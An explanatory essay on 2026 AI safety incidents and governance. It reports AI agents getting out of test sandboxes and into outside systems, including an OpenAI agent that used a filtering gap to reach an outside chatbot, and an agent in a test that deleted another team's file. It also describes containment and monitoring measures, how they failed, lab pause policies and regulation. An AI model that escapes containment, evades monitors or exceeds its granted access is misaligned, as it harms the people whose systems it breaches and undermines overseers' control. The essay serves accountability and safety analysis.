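Security specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed the people who had built the test environments. One called the incidents disclosed in July and August "preventable security mistakes." The models had been trying to complete the tests they were given. This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says Anthropic's models did not technically escape, because the connection was already there. Meta disclosed a similar case in August and also traced it to an outside tester's mistake, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens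 controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Human error played a smaller part in OpenAI's July incident, because the agents found a previously unknown flaw in their sandbox. A more careful design might still have contained them, but OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

None of this closely resembles Microsoft's decision to give ActiveX controls full access to Windows. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended the strict rule to apply, and there is no evidence that either relaxed it to please customers. They more likely failed to foresee the danger. Cost may still have affected how closely OpenAI monitored its models. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Its wider monitoring now takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models,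 according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work separately. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. In this form of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

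The stricter isolation failed a month later. On September 20, an agent practicing internet searches found a gap in the sandbox's filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that expectation applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as they should have.

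OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and abandoned the training run in which an agent had got online. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules the company now follows.

1. The training system has no live internet connection. A sandbox, a virtual machine and the boundary of the whole network each block the agent separately, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers for gaps.
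2. If the agent gets through anyway, a monitoring system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
3. Staff can also order a stop themselves. A central system called Control Room then halts the model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher's own program has a stop function.
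4. If Control Room itself fails, the model's output stops too. This is a fail-safe default of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. In September, the agent had been online for about 12 minutes before anyone received an alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. The automatic stop in the second step matters more, and it failed in September.

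The ban on internet access also applies only during training and research. Once employees begin using a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and then relies more on the model's own behavior, monitoring and Auto-review, the reviewing model it also offers to Codex customers.

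OpenAI would like to go further and require a safety case before it continues any such training run. A safety case, which the aviation and nuclear industries use, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the idea "aspirational" because nobody yet knows how to make the argument as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft.

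### Tightening during a race

OpenAI's decision to stop training shows that competition does not always weaken safety. The company wrote in August that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." In September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had advertised as a quality of its browser agent earlier that year, but the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

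Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, had not agreed to pause alongside it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. In response to its own incidents, however, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it considered nonessential, according to 北京商报.

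Less flattering explanations for OpenAI's decisions are also possible. The pauses were brief and did not interrupt ChatGPT or the services that other companies pay for. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training may therefore have been less of a loss than usual, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

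Responsibility for the harm was also unusually clear. In Anderson's account, platform companies neglect security because other people bear most of the damage. But OpenAI's agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as another company's, and everyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and members of Congress had introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Apple faced similar scrutiny in 2012 when it closed the gap that let iPhone apps copy users' address books.

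This suggests that a developer is more likely to accept delays after a public failure than before one, though the tightening may still be sincere. OpenAI seems to doubt that it can keep slowing down alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with competitors, and the company has asked governments for measures that "shift incentives."

### Promises that depend on competitors

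In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had already written that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

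Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The promise to stay more protective than a careless competitor also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards rated nine out of ten and the competitor's rated four, OpenAI could drop to five and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk is a stronger protection, but OpenAI could satisfy it by arguing that the competitor had already created most of the danger. The clause does require OpenAI to announce a change it might otherwise make quietly.

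Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, so what it now promises depends on its competitors.

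| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

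"Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. None of the promises to delay applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

Anthropic's stated reasons are direct evidence that competition influenced the change. In the policy, Anthropic warns that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic presented this as an argument about the world's safety, not its own income, but the two motives are hard to separate because both are reasons to keep building. Anthropic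 also says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the promise before a competitor had tested it.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Suppose there are two developers, one careful and one careless. If both continue, the chance of a catastrophe is 6%. If both pause to improve their safeguards, the chance falls to 2%. If only the careful one pauses, the careless one takes the lead and the chance rises to 10%. On these invented figures, a promise to pause even if the other developer continues is dangerous, and the careful developer should work for an agreement that binds both.

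Now suppose that the careful company's products push the careless one to hurry, so that the chance of catastrophe is 12% when both continue. If only the careful company paused, the chance would fall to 10%. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the claim that its presence among the leading developers makes the race safer. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company has a financial interest in believing in it.

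*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of each side's case. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, which supports both the case for coordination over acting alone and the concern that another serious competitor makes a race worse. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind can drop just enough precautions to catch up. This is a problem for promises like Anthropic's, which require the company to know how far ahead it is. However, the model contains no data, and it assumes a single winner, which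 may not fit companies that keep releasing new products.

Defenders of Anthropic's new policy can point to the requirements it added. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers pose similar risks, its board and an oversight trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Semafor reports that a board member argued for flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast." A fixed rule written in 2023 could have required the wrong safeguards in 2026, and it is more honest for a company to openly withdraw a promise it does not expect to keep.

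Critics answer that a promise to pause was useful only because it would bind Anthropic when pausing became expensive. The writer Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer think any developer's safety promises are worth much. Others ask why a competitor should promise what Anthropic would not. Zvi considered it oversimplified, but not wrong, to say that Anthropic had yielded to competition. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026.

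The critics' argument is stronger here, because the new reports can reveal a risk without obliging Anthropic to stop. But the events of 2026 also show that a company's written promises are a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI paused its most advanced training more than once, although it had reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's. Anthropic had long been known for its promise to pause, but it argued that summer that it didn't need to.

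### Moonshot and Microsoft

Some developers have also accepted limits that make their models less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than the previous one.

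The limit is real but modest. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without the company's supervision. Removing knowledge in training is one of the few safeguards that remain in a model after its weights are published, though a skilled user could try to train the missing material back in. Most customers don't pay for hacking ability, so limiting it was a smaller commercial sacrifice than slowing down a coding agent.

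Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models could have a higher commercial cost. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test would have broken this code. Customers might find such a model less useful when it gives up, or they might trust it more with their data. There is no evidence yet of how customers would react, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

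### What binds developers from outside

Governments have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Laws in California, New York and the European Union built on company policies like Anthropic's, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's August 2026 report on the EU's new powers.

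| Law | Main requirements for the largest developers | Does it fix a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
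| SB 315, Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No, but outsiders check the developer's compliance |
| AI Act, European Union, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Submit to evaluation by the European Commission | It can, because the Commission may restrict a model's sale |

Under the state laws, developers still write their own frameworks, so they can decide when, if ever, they would stop training. Publication mainly lets others see whether those commitments have changed. It would have revealed Anthropic's February revision, which the company announced anyway, but would not have prevented it. The penalties are also small relative to the developers' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2%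 of that revenue.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and keep a model off the market. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. It is unclear whether the law applies to those incidents. The containment failures happened during testing, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe a research exemption covers models still at that stage.

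American proposals for a "kill switch" would set a limit more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. California's governor has told state officials to advance a similar mechanism. Stan also reports that some experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centers and the developer may not control all of them.

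Outside evaluators have begun working inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. They publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work jointly with them and can ask for delays.

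These arrangements produce information but do not enforce a limit, since neither company has said that an evaluator can stop a training run or a release. The evaluators could still catch errors that a company's own staff have stopped noticing. Unlike NASA's internal safety office, they work for separate organizations, but they depend on access that the developers grant voluntarily.
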